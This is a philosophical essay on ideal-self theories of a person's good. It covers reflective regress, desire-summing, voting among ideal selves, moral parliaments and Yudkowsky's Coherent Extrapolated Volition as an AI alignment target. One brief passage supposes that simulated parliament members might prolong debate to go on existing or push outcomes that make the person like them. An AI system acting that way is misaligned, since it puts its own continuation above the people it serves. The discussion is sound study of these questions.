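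Suppose we measure discipline on a scale from 0 to 10, and a person at *x* wishes to be at 10 − *x*. Someone at 2 wishes to be at 8, and someone at 8 wishes to be at 2, so repeated wishing cycles between the two. Someone at 5 wishes to stay there, so 5 is a fixed point, but nobody who starts anywhere else ever reaches it. A single scale always has a fixed point if people at nearby levels wish for nearby levels, though repeated wishing may never lead to it. The person at 0 can't wish for less and the person at 10 can't wish for more, so somewhere between them the wish to move up gives way to the wish to move down.

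The result also depends on how far a person moves before she wishes again. If the person at 2 goes only a quarter of the way to 8 before she reconsiders, she reaches 3.5, where she wishes to be at 6.5. A quarter of the way there takes her to 4.25, and if she continues like this she approaches 5 instead of cycling. Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" allows for such steps but doesn't specify their size.

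Even if a series of wished-for selves approaches a limit, the person at that limit may wish he were different. Suppose that whenever a man gives away less than all of his income, he wishes he gave a percentage halfway between his current one and 100%. If he gives nothing, he wishes he gave 50%. If he gave 50%, he would wish he gave 75%, and so on toward 100%. But if he gave away everything, he might go hungry and wish he had kept half.

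If the process settles, it ends with a person who has no further wish to be different, so the instruction to keep wishing has a definite result from that starting point. If every starting point led to the same person, as would happen if reflection were a contraction, the choice of starting point wouldn't matter.

But settling wouldn't show that the final person is a good guide. The smug man who has never wanted to be different is already a fixed point, and so is the Ruth who wants only to make paper clips, if she is happy with that. People can stop wishing to be different because they have no faults they object to, or because they can no longer notice their faults.

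Even if repeated wishes to be different eventually settled, that wouldn't show that the actual self would accept the result. A shy man may wish he were a little bolder, the bolder man may wish the same, and after thirty such wishes the result may be a bully who is content as he is. Each man approves of the next, but the shy man would be appalled by the last. If he wanted his own wishes to decide who he should be, he has more reason to stop somewhere along the way than to follow the process to its end. A person might still learn something useful from wishes that cycle and never settle. A spontaneous man who wishes he were disciplined, and who would then wish he were spontaneous again, could learn that what he envies in disciplined people is partly their distance from his own troubles.

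### Whether the checking has to end

We could use a better procedure to check the one we have, instead of asking what the next person wishes. Carlsmith considers defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with ten more copies thinking about each step for a thousand years before it counts. He then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, a billion years, or more layers of checking. The number of checkers grows quickly with each layer. If one step needs ten checkers, and each checker takes one step that needs ten more, three layers require 1,110 checkers.

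Any series of checks must go on for ever, stop at a procedure that nobody checks, or return to an earlier procedure. Returning is no better than using a procedure to justify itself, since two kinds of brainwashing could each lead people to approve of the other. Stopping seems arbitrary, because the last procedure might contain a mistake that another check would have found.

If Ruth uses an ideal self only as evidence, the series doesn't need a natural end. She can sleep on her decision, ask a friend whether she has overlooked anything, and stop when another check isn't worth the trouble. Some people recommend improving oneself in small steps, with each version of oneself approving the next step. For example, someone exhausted and in danger could first get to safety and rest, and decide what to do next once she is rested. But even a supporter admits that the method is most useful for fixing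 obvious problems, and that the person still has to decide afterwards which improvements are best. Like the shy man, she might also approve of every step and be horrified by where they lead.

If the procedure grounds Ruth's good, it must yield an answer, but it may not need a last check. Suppose the verdicts after successive layers are orchestra, nursing, orchestra, and then nursing at every later layer. Nursing could then be good for her because the verdict eventually stops changing. Similarly, the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … equals 1 although it has no last term. If the verdicts kept changing forever, there would be no such answer. Different series of layers, such as one that adds more copies and another that adds more time, might also settle on different verdicts.

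Some of the extra checks may find slips in reasoning or false beliefs about hospitals. These are errors about independent facts, so looking for them makes sense on any account, and the search could in principle end when none were left. But suppose the ten copies have made no such errors, and a hundred copies would still reach a different verdict. If nothing is good for Ruth independently of the procedure, the ten haven't missed anything. They are mistaken only if the hundred have more authority, and that authority can't come from larger groups being better at discovering what is good for her.

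So the feeling that every procedure needs a better one to approve it depends partly on the picture of value that these accounts reject. Giving up that picture reduces the pressure to keep checking, but it also removes the obvious reason to prefer the hundred copies to the ten, or the ten to Ruth. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose for herself which of her possible selves to listen to.

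## Ways to settle on a single ideal self

If Ruth has to choose which of her possible selves to listen to, she will want a way to narrow them down, ideally to one. Philosophers have suggested idealising her less, keeping the ideal self as close as possible to the woman she is now, letting her pick, and changing her only in small steps that she approves.

### Idealising less

Many of the difficulties come from how much an ideal self has to know. The most cautious remedy is to correct only the false beliefs behind a desire, as in Williams's case of the man with the petrol. Suppose Ruth leans towards the orchestra because she believes nurses never have time to play, when the local hospital has its own string quartet. We correct that belief and change nothing else about her. The corrected Ruth could exist, and we have few details to settle arbitrarily. But Ruth's conflict doesn't come mainly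 from false beliefs. She may well remain torn, and then there is one ideal Ruth who has no wish about which career to choose.

This remedy also doesn't supply facts or experiences that people lack. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, may believe that milk will settle his stomach. Correcting this belief removes his reason for drinking milk, but it doesn't make him want clear fluids, because he still doesn't know that they would help. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no false belief to correct. We could supply what these people lack, but we would then have to decide how much to supply, which is the question we hoped to avoid.

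A more radical proposal is not to idealise at all. Murphy finds a "remarkable consensus" among desire theorists that a person's good depends on what she would desire in hypothetical conditions. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, explains how a theory could manage without them. We can compare two possible lives by asking which of them a person prefers as a whole, as Rawls does when his well-informed deliberator reviews plans of life. Or we can look at the desires she would actually have while living each life, and add up how well that life satisfies them:

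balance = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires

Heathwood favours adding up. On his view, the life with the greater balance is better for her, whichever life she prefers beforehand.

He illustrates the difference with someone who wants to go cycling and doesn't know that it will rain. If we go by what he prefers now, cycling is best, so we have to imagine him with an accurate forecast to get the right answer. If we add up his desires, we don't need to, because he would strongly want to be somewhere else if he were out in the rain, but would only wish the weather were better if he were at home.

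The same method handles most of the cases that made idealising attractive. The man who drinks petrol will badly want the pain to stop, and so will Lonnie after his milk. The woman who has never tasted pineapple will want more once she starts eating it. In *The problem of defective desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends this approach against the objection that getting what we want is sometimes bad for us. He reports that the philosopher James Griffin called the objection "overwhelming", but replies that each supposedly defective desire either isn't defective or is defective in a way the theory allows for. The cyclist's desire is defective in a way the theory allows for, because satisfying it would frustrate stronger desires later.

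Adding up desires also leaves room for self-sacrifice. In an example of Mark Overvold's, a father gives up his life so that the insurance money can send his four sons to college. Heathwood adds that the father is fully informed and knows he would otherwise have a long, satisfying life with occasional spells of guilt. If a fully informed person's preferences determine what is good for him, dying young is best for this man and he has sacrificed nothing. But the longer life would satisfy far more of his desires, so on Heathwood's theory he does sacrifice something for his sons.

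Suppose the satisfied desires in Ruth's orchestral life add up to 70 and the frustrated ones to 30, while in her nursing life they add up to 60 and 15. The balances are 40 and 45, so nursing is slightly better for her. This comparison doesn't use an ideal Ruth, so it doesn't matter whether one could exist. The answer is also fairly stable. If we have misjudged the strength of every desire by up to 10%, the orchestra's balance can change by at most 10 and nursing's by at most 7.5, so the orchestra might come out ahead, but by no more than 12.5 points.

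Changing which desires we count can make a much larger difference. Derek Parfit imagines giving someone an addictive drug that makes him want another injection every morning. He always has a supply, and neither the craving nor the injection is pleasant or unpleasant. If we add up desires, the addiction benefits him, because every day he has a strong desire and satisfies it. Parfit suggests counting only a person's preferences about her life as a whole, or about large parts of it. But this takes us back to comparing whole lives, and the father's early death would again count as the best thing for him.

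Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, tries to handle both cases by distinguishing being disposed to get something from finding it genuinely appealing, and counting only the second kind of desire. This excludes the addict's craving if the injections don't appeal to him. It also explains why a man can have a terrible month giving up smoking, even though at every moment he does what he most wants, which is not to smoke. Not smoking doesn't appeal to him the way a cigarette does.

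So if Ruth got up for night shifts only because she thought she ought to, doing so would add nothing to the balance of her nursing life. Her enjoyment of applause would count in favour of the orchestra even if she was ashamed of it. Heathwood doesn't claim to have strictly defined genuine attraction, so some cases will be hard to classify. We also need a rule for desires a person has lost. Suppose that for twenty years Ruth wants to still be performing at sixty, but she loses interest at fifty-five and performs at sixty out of habit. If we count her earlier desire, performing at sixty satisfies it, but otherwise it may satisfy nothing. A few such decisions could reverse a 5-point lead.

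Adding up desires also gives Ruth's present wishes no more weight than equally strong desires she would have later. Heathwood considers the objection that a person's good must be connected with what she cares about now. He replies that her future concerns are hers too, and that some people can't bring themselves to care about their own future welfare. This is a good reply in the case of someone who refuses to see a dentist. But if a life of touring would give Ruth an enormous appetite for applause and then satisfy it, that life could have the highest balance while making her the person she hopes not to become. Heathwood might be right that this life would be best for her, but she could still ask whether to choose it, since his theory, unlike the one it replaces, allows that people sometimes have aims other than their own good.

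### Staying close to the actual self

Someone who thinks Ruth's present concerns deserve more weight could keep the ideal self but require it to resemble her. Ruth should then follow the coherent, well-informed version of herself that is most like her now. Some philosophers of science similarly recommend that, when theories explain the evidence equally well, we prefer the one that requires us to give up the fewest of our existing beliefs.

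To apply the rule, we have to measure how much of herself Ruth would give up in each version. Suppose she can become coherent either by dropping her desire to perform and becoming a nurse, or by dropping three weaker desires (to care for patients, to live near her family and to care less about applause) and becoming a cellist.

| What we measure | Given up by the nurse | Given up by the cellist | Closer to Ruth |
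|---|---|---|---|
| Number of desires | 1 | 3 | The nurse |
| Total strength | 9 | 7 | The cellist |
| Total years she has had them | 10 | 25 | The nurse |

We could also count how many of her other attitudes depend on each desire. None of these measures is obviously right, and the result of even the simplest depends on how we describe her. If we divide her desire to perform into a love of Bach, a love of touring, an attachment to her colleagues and a taste for concert halls, the nurse gives up four desires instead of one, and the cellist becomes the closer of the two.

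The philosopher who introduced Greenie, the environmentalist with both peaceful and violent ideal selves, doubts that closeness to the actual self should matter, even if we could measure it. We idealise people because their actual attitudes are confused and badly informed, so it seems odd to favour an ideal self for preserving more of those attitudes. On this view, idealisation starts from the actual self, but the actual self has no authority of its own. Every ideal self is Ruth without her ignorance and errors, so none is more truly Ruth than the others.

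The rule also faces a dilemma. If closeness is valuable whatever Ruth thinks of it, subjectivists can't appeal to it, because they base her reasons on her own attitudes. If closeness is simply part of what idealising a person means, every ideal self is already close enough, and closeness can't decide between them.

A defender can point out that subjectivists already give special standing to certain psychological facts about Ruth, because they start from her attitudes, not her neighbour's. If those facts had no authority, it would be hard to explain why her ideal self's wishes should matter to her more than anyone else's. The defender can also answer the dilemma by saying that being ideal is a matter of degree, and that a version of Ruth who abandons nine of her ten main concerns is a worse idealisation of her than one who abandons only two.

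This second answer conflicts with the objection's generous assumption that any consistent set of a person's desires and values can serve as the starting point for an ideal self. If Ruth had ten mutually compatible desires, she would have 1,023 possible starting points, including one that consisted only of her taste for liquorice. An ideal self built up from a taste for liquorice seems to have a weaker claim to speak for Ruth than one who shares most of her concerns. This standard would exclude many eccentric ideal selves, but it wouldn't help us choose between the nurse and the cellist, who both keep most of what she cares about.

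If every sensible measure of closeness picks the same self, the defender can claim that the ideal self is unique and stable. This probably happens with a smoker who has one unwanted craving. In Ruth's case the measures disagree, and the defender could say that her choice is open. The rule also preserves faults that fit well with the rest of a person. For example, the coherent version of Huck Finn most like the actual one might turn Jim in.

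### Letting the actual self choose

Greenie's inventor proposes that a person should do what one particular ideal self would want her to do, the one her actual self would choose to be if she knew about all of them. This is called the trusteeship solution, after an arrangement in which one person manages another's affairs for her benefit without having to follow her instructions. Once Ruth has chosen an ideal self, that self decides what aims she should pursue and how to pursue them, even where this conflicts with her present preferences.

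Suppose Ruth could compare all her ideal selves. The nurse and the cellist would each have an outlook and a plan for a whole life, so Ruth would be comparing two people as well as two careers. She might like the idea of touring but dislike the person who had spent thirty years doing it. People sometimes reason like this, for example when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become someone who would succeed in it.

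The actual Ruth can have the final say, even though her ignorance and inconsistency were the reasons for idealising her. Idealisation has already removed the options that depend on errors. The remaining selves are equally ideal, so she can't go wrong by choosing one that another ideal self would have rejected.

Ruth can't choose the wrong ideal self, but she can still make a mistake by living up to none of them. Suppose she chooses the nurse and a few months later starts living like the cellist. This can be a mistake even though the cellist was also one of her ideal selves, because her ideal selves change as she does. She has now made a commitment, paid her fees and perhaps turned down the orchestra, and any ideal version of her has to take this into account. Switching is a mistake if no well-informed, coherent version of her would give up nursing at this point, but not otherwise.

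That may be acceptable, but the proposal also needs Ruth's choice to be determinate. Its inventor grants that the problem of too many ideal selves would remain if the actual self's response were indeterminate. Ruth's response could well be indeterminate, since it might depend on which of the two women she met first. Trusteeship gives a unique and stable answer only for a person who would always pick the same ideal self.

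It is also unclear how much Ruth should know when she chooses. If she has to experience every candidate's life first, she becomes the kind of fully informed judge whose existence was in doubt. If she reads only a short description of each woman, she remains herself, but her choice may depend on how we write the descriptions.

We can rely on the choice a person actually makes instead of a hypothetical one. The essay that introduced galaxy Joe, the man with a brain the size of a galaxy, argues for something like this. Its author thinks a person partly creates herself by choosing, so she isn't yet a finished self whose values we could discover by working out what she would want in other circumstances.

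The argument begins with someone who believes that she should do whatever she would do if she had full information. Suppose she then gets full information and asks what she should do. By her own standard, she should do whatever she would do in exactly her present situation. But that is whatever she decides she should do, so she has learned nothing. Nobody better informed is left to consult, and she has to make up her mind. The author thinks people need to make such choices throughout their lives, not only when they run out of facts.

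On this view, every ideal self is an adviser whose guidance a person can refuse. A friend of the author's was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. The author replies that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every reasonable way of idealising him led to it. Ruth can likewise treat the nurse and the cellist as advisers, trusting them as far as they seem wise and kind to her and stopping when they don't.

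On this view, Ruth can still be wrong about the facts. If she joins the orchestra believing that its tour lasts three months when it lasts ten, she has made an ordinary mistake. But if she understands both careers and makes the orchestra part of who she is, no fact about her earlier values shows that she should have chosen otherwise. If she later regrets the choice, the regret gives her something new to respond to but doesn't prove that she chose wrongly. The author accepts that such choices are in a sense infallible and admits having no complete account of how they differ from arbitrary ones. One difference is that people usually come to care about a vocation they choose, but remain indifferent between two identical tins of soup after picking one.

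There is no single answer until Ruth chooses, so she can't use it to decide, and its authority comes from her. The proposal therefore removes what made an ideal self attractive, which was the hope that she could learn something new about her choice from it.

It also needs to limit which choices count. If every choice helped to create a person's values, the unwilling addict would make the drug part of his ideal each time he gave in. We could count only choices that a person makes calmly, with good information, or without being manipulated, but accounts of idealisation already use these conditions. Ruling out hypnosis and lies is easy to defend, but Ruth would still have to decide whether to trust her calm choices or her passionate ones.

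### Changing by approved steps

A person who distrusts both distant ideal selves and sudden choices could improve herself in small steps, with each version of her approving the next. Ruth might pay off a debt so that money worries don't distort her judgment, and then spend a week on a ward.

A 2012 proposal for specifying the aims of a powerful AI used a related idea. It described a hypothetical person with an extremely powerful computer and practically unlimited time, who could first improve the conditions he was thinking in and only then decide what the AI should value. Its author later called small, approved steps a useful way to find out what is good, but agreed that they don't work as a definition of it.

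Steps like these make existence easy to establish, because each Ruth differs only modestly from one we already know to be possible. They also have some authority, since Ruth agrees to each change. But she may approve of more than one next step. If she would agree to spend a year with the orchestra, and just as readily to spend it at the hospital, the method leads to two different women and gives us no reason to prefer either.

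Even a step that looks neutral can favour one side of a conflict. When a group reforms itself, an early change in its rules can shift power to some of its members, who then control the later reforms. Something similar might happen within one person. Suppose Ruth's ambition to nurse depends on self-discipline, while her love of music depends on giving in to strong feelings. Improving her self-discipline first seems harmless, because it would help her as both a nurse and a cellist. But the improved Ruth, who will approve the next step, may find it easier to suppress the feelings that drew her to music.

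Like the shy man whose wishes led to a bully, Ruth could approve every step and end up as someone she would now reject. Suppose *x*, the weight she gives to music on a scale from 0 to 1, starts at 0.5, and she doesn't want to become anyone with an *x* above 0.7. If each Ruth along the way accepts a further increase of 0.02, *x* reaches 0.7 at the tenth step and 0.9 at the twentieth. None of them objects to the next step, because none has to compare its result with the original Ruth.

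Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose constraints that bear on this problem. Their subject is AI systems that change what people want, such as recommendation systems that encourage a taste for short videos. They don't think such influence is always bad, or avoidable, so they ask which changes a system may bring about. They suggest five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: the process shouldn't create too much conflict among a person's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values.
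- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back with the preferences she has at the end, she shouldn't be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: the process shouldn't change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it shouldn't increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain it is what she wants, the more the process should keep her options open.

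Reflective endorsement does little to protect the actual Ruth, because the woman at 0.9 could pass this test as easily as a self-ratifying procedure passes its own test. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when we ask, and they mention requiring endorsement over a longer period instead.

Bounded influence is more useful. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the process with the preferences she would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They limit both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. They describe the limit at each moment as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula also limits how far she can move from the baseline. If the baseline Ruth stays at 0.5 and the largest permitted gap is 0.2, the process can never take her past 0.7, however slowly it moves and however willingly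 she approves each step.

Their limit on the sum is stricter than it looks because it counts a lasting change again in every period. If Ruth moves to 0.6 and stays there for ten periods, the gap of 0.1 adds up to 1, although she stopped changing after the first period. A lasting change can therefore exceed the limit when a larger but temporary one does not.

These limits depend on the choice of baseline. If Ruth would have drifted to 0.8 without help, a permitted gap of 0.2 lets the process take her anywhere from 0.6 to 1, a range that includes many people she now hopes not to become. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline varies with the context, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They also recognise that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable if a person's preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction.

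The constraints can also conflict. Suppose Ruth is so torn that inner coherence requires her weight for music to move by at least 0.3, but bounded influence allows a move of only 0.2. Then no process can satisfy both constraints, and the condition of existence fails. We could relax one of the constraints, but we would need a reason for choosing that one. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their constraints are the only correct ones, and they say we need further value judgments to decide which changes are improvements.

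A simpler safeguard is to give the actual Ruth a veto over every stage, not just the next one. She could then stop the process at 0.7, and the shy man could refuse to become a bully. But a veto also lets people block changes that they would be right to make but can't yet appreciate. A student trying to learn to love classical music might refuse to become someone who spends every evening at concerts, and the actual Huck might refuse to become a boy who saw nothing wrong in helping Jim.

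We could make the veto better informed by having a copy of Ruth explore a change first, while unchanged copies watched over her and heard her report. They could stop her if she seemed to be losing her mind or had started lying. They would find it harder to judge a report that she had come to love something they didn't understand. If they trusted her, they might be following someone who had gone wrong, but if they refused, Ruth would never become anyone whose values she couldn't already understand.

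## Ways to get an answer from several ideal selves

Ruth may try all these methods and still have several ideal selves who disagree. She could then stop looking for the right one and try to get an answer from all of them together. Suppose she has seven ideal selves and four lives to choose from: touring with the orchestra (A), teaching the cello (B), nursing (C) and managing her uncle's car-hire firm (D). Each ideal self is consistent and as well informed as Ruth could become, and they rank the lives like this:

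| Ideal selves | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A (orchestra) | B (teaching) | C (nursing) | D (car hire) |
| Two | B (teaching) | C (nursing) | A (orchestra) | D (car hire) |
| Two | C (nursing) | B (teaching) | A (orchestra) | D (car hire) |

### What every ideal self accepts

The most cautious rule, the one suggested for Greenie, counts one life as better than another only if every ideal self prefers it. This rules out car hire, which all seven put last. It doesn't rank the other three lives against each other, because for each pair at least two ideal selves disagree with the rest.

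Some philosophers use the same idea, called supervaluation, to explain vague words. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but we could give it one by choosing a maximum number of hairs, and many choices would fit how people use the word. On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable boundary, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. So it is true that a man with no hair is bald, and neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is. "What Ruth's ideal self wants" would be vague in the same way, and each of the seven ideal selves would be one acceptable way of making it precise.

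The theory oddly implies that one of the four lives is best for Ruth, because every ideal self has a favourite, but it isn't true that the orchestra is best, or that teaching is, or that nursing is. Similarly, it is true that some exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, although this isn't true of any particular number. We can accept this about baldness because nobody needs the number. But if we told Ruth that one of her lives was best, she would naturally try to find out which, and that question has no answer.

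Unanimous agreement is also easily lost, since an eighth ideal self who loved car hire would remove the only verdict we have. We could instead require the support of only five of the seven selves. Teaching would then rank above nursing, since five prefer it.

Asking for less than unanimity can lead Ruth in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A. A consistent self must reject at least one step of any circle, so seven selves make at least seven rejections between them. If at least five selves must support each step, at most two can reject it. A circle of three lives then allows only six rejections, so it can't happen, but a circle of four allows eight, so it can. If six selves must support each step, a circle needs at least seven lives. Ruth surely has more than seven possible lives, so only unanimity guarantees that these selves will never lead her in a circle.

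### Whether full rationality would bring agreement

Unanimity would be enough if ideal selves agreed about everything, and Michael Smith once argued that they would. In *The Moral Problem*, he claimed that all fully rational agents would converge in their desires, whatever desires they started with, and that people have reasons for action only if they would converge. Sobel (1999) examined both claims in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* and found neither justified.

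Smith knew that rational people would still have different tastes, and he treated those tastes as part of their circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a good wine bar nearby would give him a reason to go there. This might remove some of the disagreement among Ruth's ideal selves. The four who don't care much for performing might accept that if they loved it as the other three do, they would want to join the orchestra.

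This doesn't work for ideals. Sobel borrows a contrast from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. But Gibbard wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Ruth's wish to care less about applause is more like his opposition to cruelty, because she doesn't think that loving applause would make it a good thing to live for. So for Smith's convergence to occur, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes, and then share all their ideals, including personal ones that nobody expects other people to share. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring how they look.

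Smith's evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped to end some disputes that once seemed hopeless. Sobel replies that people have often agreed for other reasons, such as a persuasive speaker, a shared upbringing, religious authority, or dissenters being unable to object. Smith would need cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Even agreement among everyone alive wouldn't be enough, since we could then make ourselves right by killing dissenters. Sobel also finds it absurd that a lack of convergence would leave him with no reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream he likes over one that disgusts him.

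*convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), a blog post in Smith's defence, compares desires with beliefs that we can justify without observation, such as beliefs about mathematics. It argues that we have as much reason to expect convergence among fully coherent desires as among fully coherent beliefs of that kind. But mathematicians from very different backgrounds can check one another's proofs and usually end up agreeing, while there is no similar record of agreement for desires.

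Smith now thinks that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each try to make their moral beliefs and desires as coherent as possible. Each considers the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could justify to one another. To show that one of them reasoned badly, Smith would have to say which premises deserve to be believed. He can't choose the premises that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he was using convergence to show that there is such a truth. In 1994 he blamed failures to converge on group-think and intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't define these without assuming the answer.

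Ruth needs much less agreement than Smith did. Her ideal selves have to agree only with one another, and they all started as the same woman, so they may still agree even though his argument fails. But its failure removes one reason to expect that they will. Sobel also warns that we can find agreement almost anywhere if we describe what people want in general enough terms. All seven ideal selves want Ruth to lead a good life, but that doesn't help her choose which life to lead.

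### Three ways to count the votes

If the ideal selves disagree, they could vote. Car hire has no chance of winning, so we can leave it out and compare the other three lives under three well-known voting rules.

| Rule | Orchestra (A) | Teaching (B) | Nursing (C) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first places | 3 | 2 | 2 | Orchestra |
| Head-to-head contests | Loses both, 3–4 | Beats A 4–3 and C 5–2 | Beats A 4–3, loses to B 2–5 | Teaching |
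| Borda count | 6 points | 9 points | 6 points | Teaching |

The Borda count gives a life two points for each self that ranks it first, one for each that ranks it second and none for third, so it uses the whole of each ranking. Counting only first places would select the orchestra, even though four of the seven selves rank it last and it would lose a majority vote against either of the other lives.

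Teaching does well because it lies between the other two. It keeps Ruth's music and lets her look after people. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if the options lie along a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite, then the middle voter's favourite beats every other option head to head. If we line up Ruth's selves from orchestra to nursing, the fourth of the seven favours teaching. This suggests that voting might protect people from their more extreme ideal selves. In Greenie's case, the terrorist and the cult leader would probably lose to the marine biologist. But it isn't obvious that Greenie's careers lie along a single line, or why extremeness should be what we measure.

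A small change can leave majority voting without a winner. Suppose the two selves who put nursing first swap their second and third choices, so that they prefer the orchestra to teaching. Now a majority of five to two prefers the orchestra to teaching, while majorities of five to two and four to three still prefer teaching to nursing and nursing to the orchestra. Each self's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda count still gives an answer, with 8 points for the orchestra, 7 for teaching and 6 for nursing, but its winner has changed from teaching to the orchestra although no self has changed her favourite.

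Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can handle every combination of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only the voters' rankings of those two, and also avoid making one voter a dictator. Societies accept imperfect rules because they need to make decisions and an imperfect rule is better than a fight. Someone who claims that a vote among Ruth's ideal selves determines what is good for her also has to explain why it should be decided by one imperfect rule rather than another.

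### How many ideal selves there are

Nobody knows how to count ideal selves the way we count voters in an election. Suppose we left out two selves who are almost exactly like the three who favour the orchestra, except that one prefers Brahms to Bach and the other likes longer tours. With these two included, the orchestra has five first places out of nine and beats each of the other lives by five votes to four. Teaching still wins the Borda count by 11 points to 10, but adding four near-copies instead of two would put the orchestra ahead by 14 to 13.

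We could give one vote to each type of self instead of one to each self. Ruth's seven selves fall into three types, so teaching would beat each of the other two lives by two votes to one. But we have to decide how similar two selves must be to count as one type, and any measure of similarity raises the same questions as measuring how close an ideal self is to the actual Ruth.

Another suggestion is to weight each self by the share of possible courses of reflection that lead to her, but that share depends on how finely we divide the experiences. Suppose Ruth's ideal self favours music if she begins with a musical experience and nursing if she begins with the ward. If there are two experiences, a concert and a day on the ward, half of the possible orders begin with music. But we could equally well divide the concert into a rehearsal, a performance and the applause. Then 18 of the 24 possible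 orders begin with music, and the musical selves' weight rises from half to three quarters.

The Borda count has the same problem with lives. Suppose we add two slightly worse versions of the orchestra life, say with smaller hotel rooms, and each of the original seven selves ranks them just below the original. With five lives to rank, first place is worth four points and last place none. The orchestra now gets 20 points, teaching 17 and nursing 14, even though none of the selves has changed how she ranks the original three lives.

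Someone who uses ideal selves only as evidence has a reason to discount copies. If seven independent advisers each had a 60% chance of being right about which of two lives was better, a majority of them would be right about 71% of the time. Two advisers who always agreed because they relied on the same source would provide no more evidence than one. Ruth's ideal selves all derive from Ruth, so she should give seven of them less weight than seven independent advisers. This reason for discounting copies doesn't apply on a theory where the vote itself determines what is good for her.

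### A verdict that leaves her unmoved

Suppose we solve all these problems and the vote favors teaching. The philosopher who invented Greenie thinks that suitable voting rules can probably be found, but doubts that their results could matter to a person in the right way. Williams wanted a person's reasons to be able to motivate her. If Ruth's reasons depend on a complicated vote among many hypothetical versions of herself, she will hardly ever know what they are. Even if someone told her the result, she could be indifferent to it without being irrational.

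Part of the worry is that the selves may support the same life for incompatible reasons. Three of Ruth's selves accept teaching as second best because it keeps her in music, and two because it keeps her away from the stage. Only two want it most. So the verdict doesn't reflect any single outlook that Ruth could come to share. The same philosopher admits this isn't decisive, but prefers to let the actual self choose one ideal self to trust.

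The objection is weaker for some verdicts than others. Learning that none of her ideal selves ranks teaching below second place could easily move Ruth, though a one-vote majority for nursing might move her less.

If Ruth consults her ideal selves only for evidence, she can find a result persuasive without sharing any of their reasons for it, as people do when they trust a jury's verdict.

### Parliaments of possible selves

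A vote on one question also ignores how much each self cares about it. Some writers on coherent extrapolated volition proposed simulating versions of a person. Those versions could form a parliament, where they would trade as well as vote. This idea adapts a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom designed for people who aren't sure which moral theory is right. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that a member of such a parliament can use much of her limited influence on the decision that matters most to her.

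Suppose Ruth's parliament has to settle both her career and where she lives, and the two selves who favour teaching care mainly about keeping her near her family. They might vote for the orchestra if its three supporters agreed that she would live in her home town between tours. The orchestra would then win by five votes to two. This seems fairer than a simple vote, but the result depends on which questions the members can trade over, since they couldn't make this bargain if Ruth's home weren't on the agenda.

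The parliament also needs suitable members. If most of Ruth's possible lives would drive her mad, choosing members at random could produce a mad majority. Sane members might still act in their own interest, by prolonging the debate to go on existing or by arguing for whichever life would make Ruth most like them.

What the members will accept also depends on what happens if they can't agree. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if negotiations fail. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in this. Suppose one member in a hundred wants to ruin things for the rest. For an ordinary member, a good outcome is worth 1, getting nothing is worth 0, and rule by the spoiler is worth −100. Even if every other dictator would please her, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to her. She would do better to give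 the spoiler everything it wants in exchange for an outcome worth 0 to her. Yudkowsky accepts that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the fallback. If the members are one woman's ideal selves, the spoiler might be an ideal self who despises the woman as she is now.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) addresses the problem of disagreement on the scale of all humanity. Yudkowsky wanted a very powerful AI to act on what humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. "Volition" is his word for what a person would want after such changes, rather than what she decides now.

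Yudkowsky's example of someone becoming more the person he wishes he were is Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish not to hate would grow stronger over the years, even after he stopped believing in celestial beings, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. So he leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Testing whether a wish about oneself would last is better than letting every such wish override the desires it condemns. Huck Finn's wish for the backbone to turn Jim in, for instance, might not last.

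Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far we can rely on an extrapolated wish:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. If each of Ruth's seven ideal selves is equally likely to result, she has a 43% chance of wanting the orchestra and a 29% chance each of wanting teaching and nursing.
- *Muddle* is how far the wish contradicts itself. Someone who would refuse a banana if he got one, and complain if he didn't, is muddled. So is Bykvist's man, who would prefer being single if he married and being married if he stayed single.
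- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree. At a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible, as Joe finds galaxy Joe's patterns of light.

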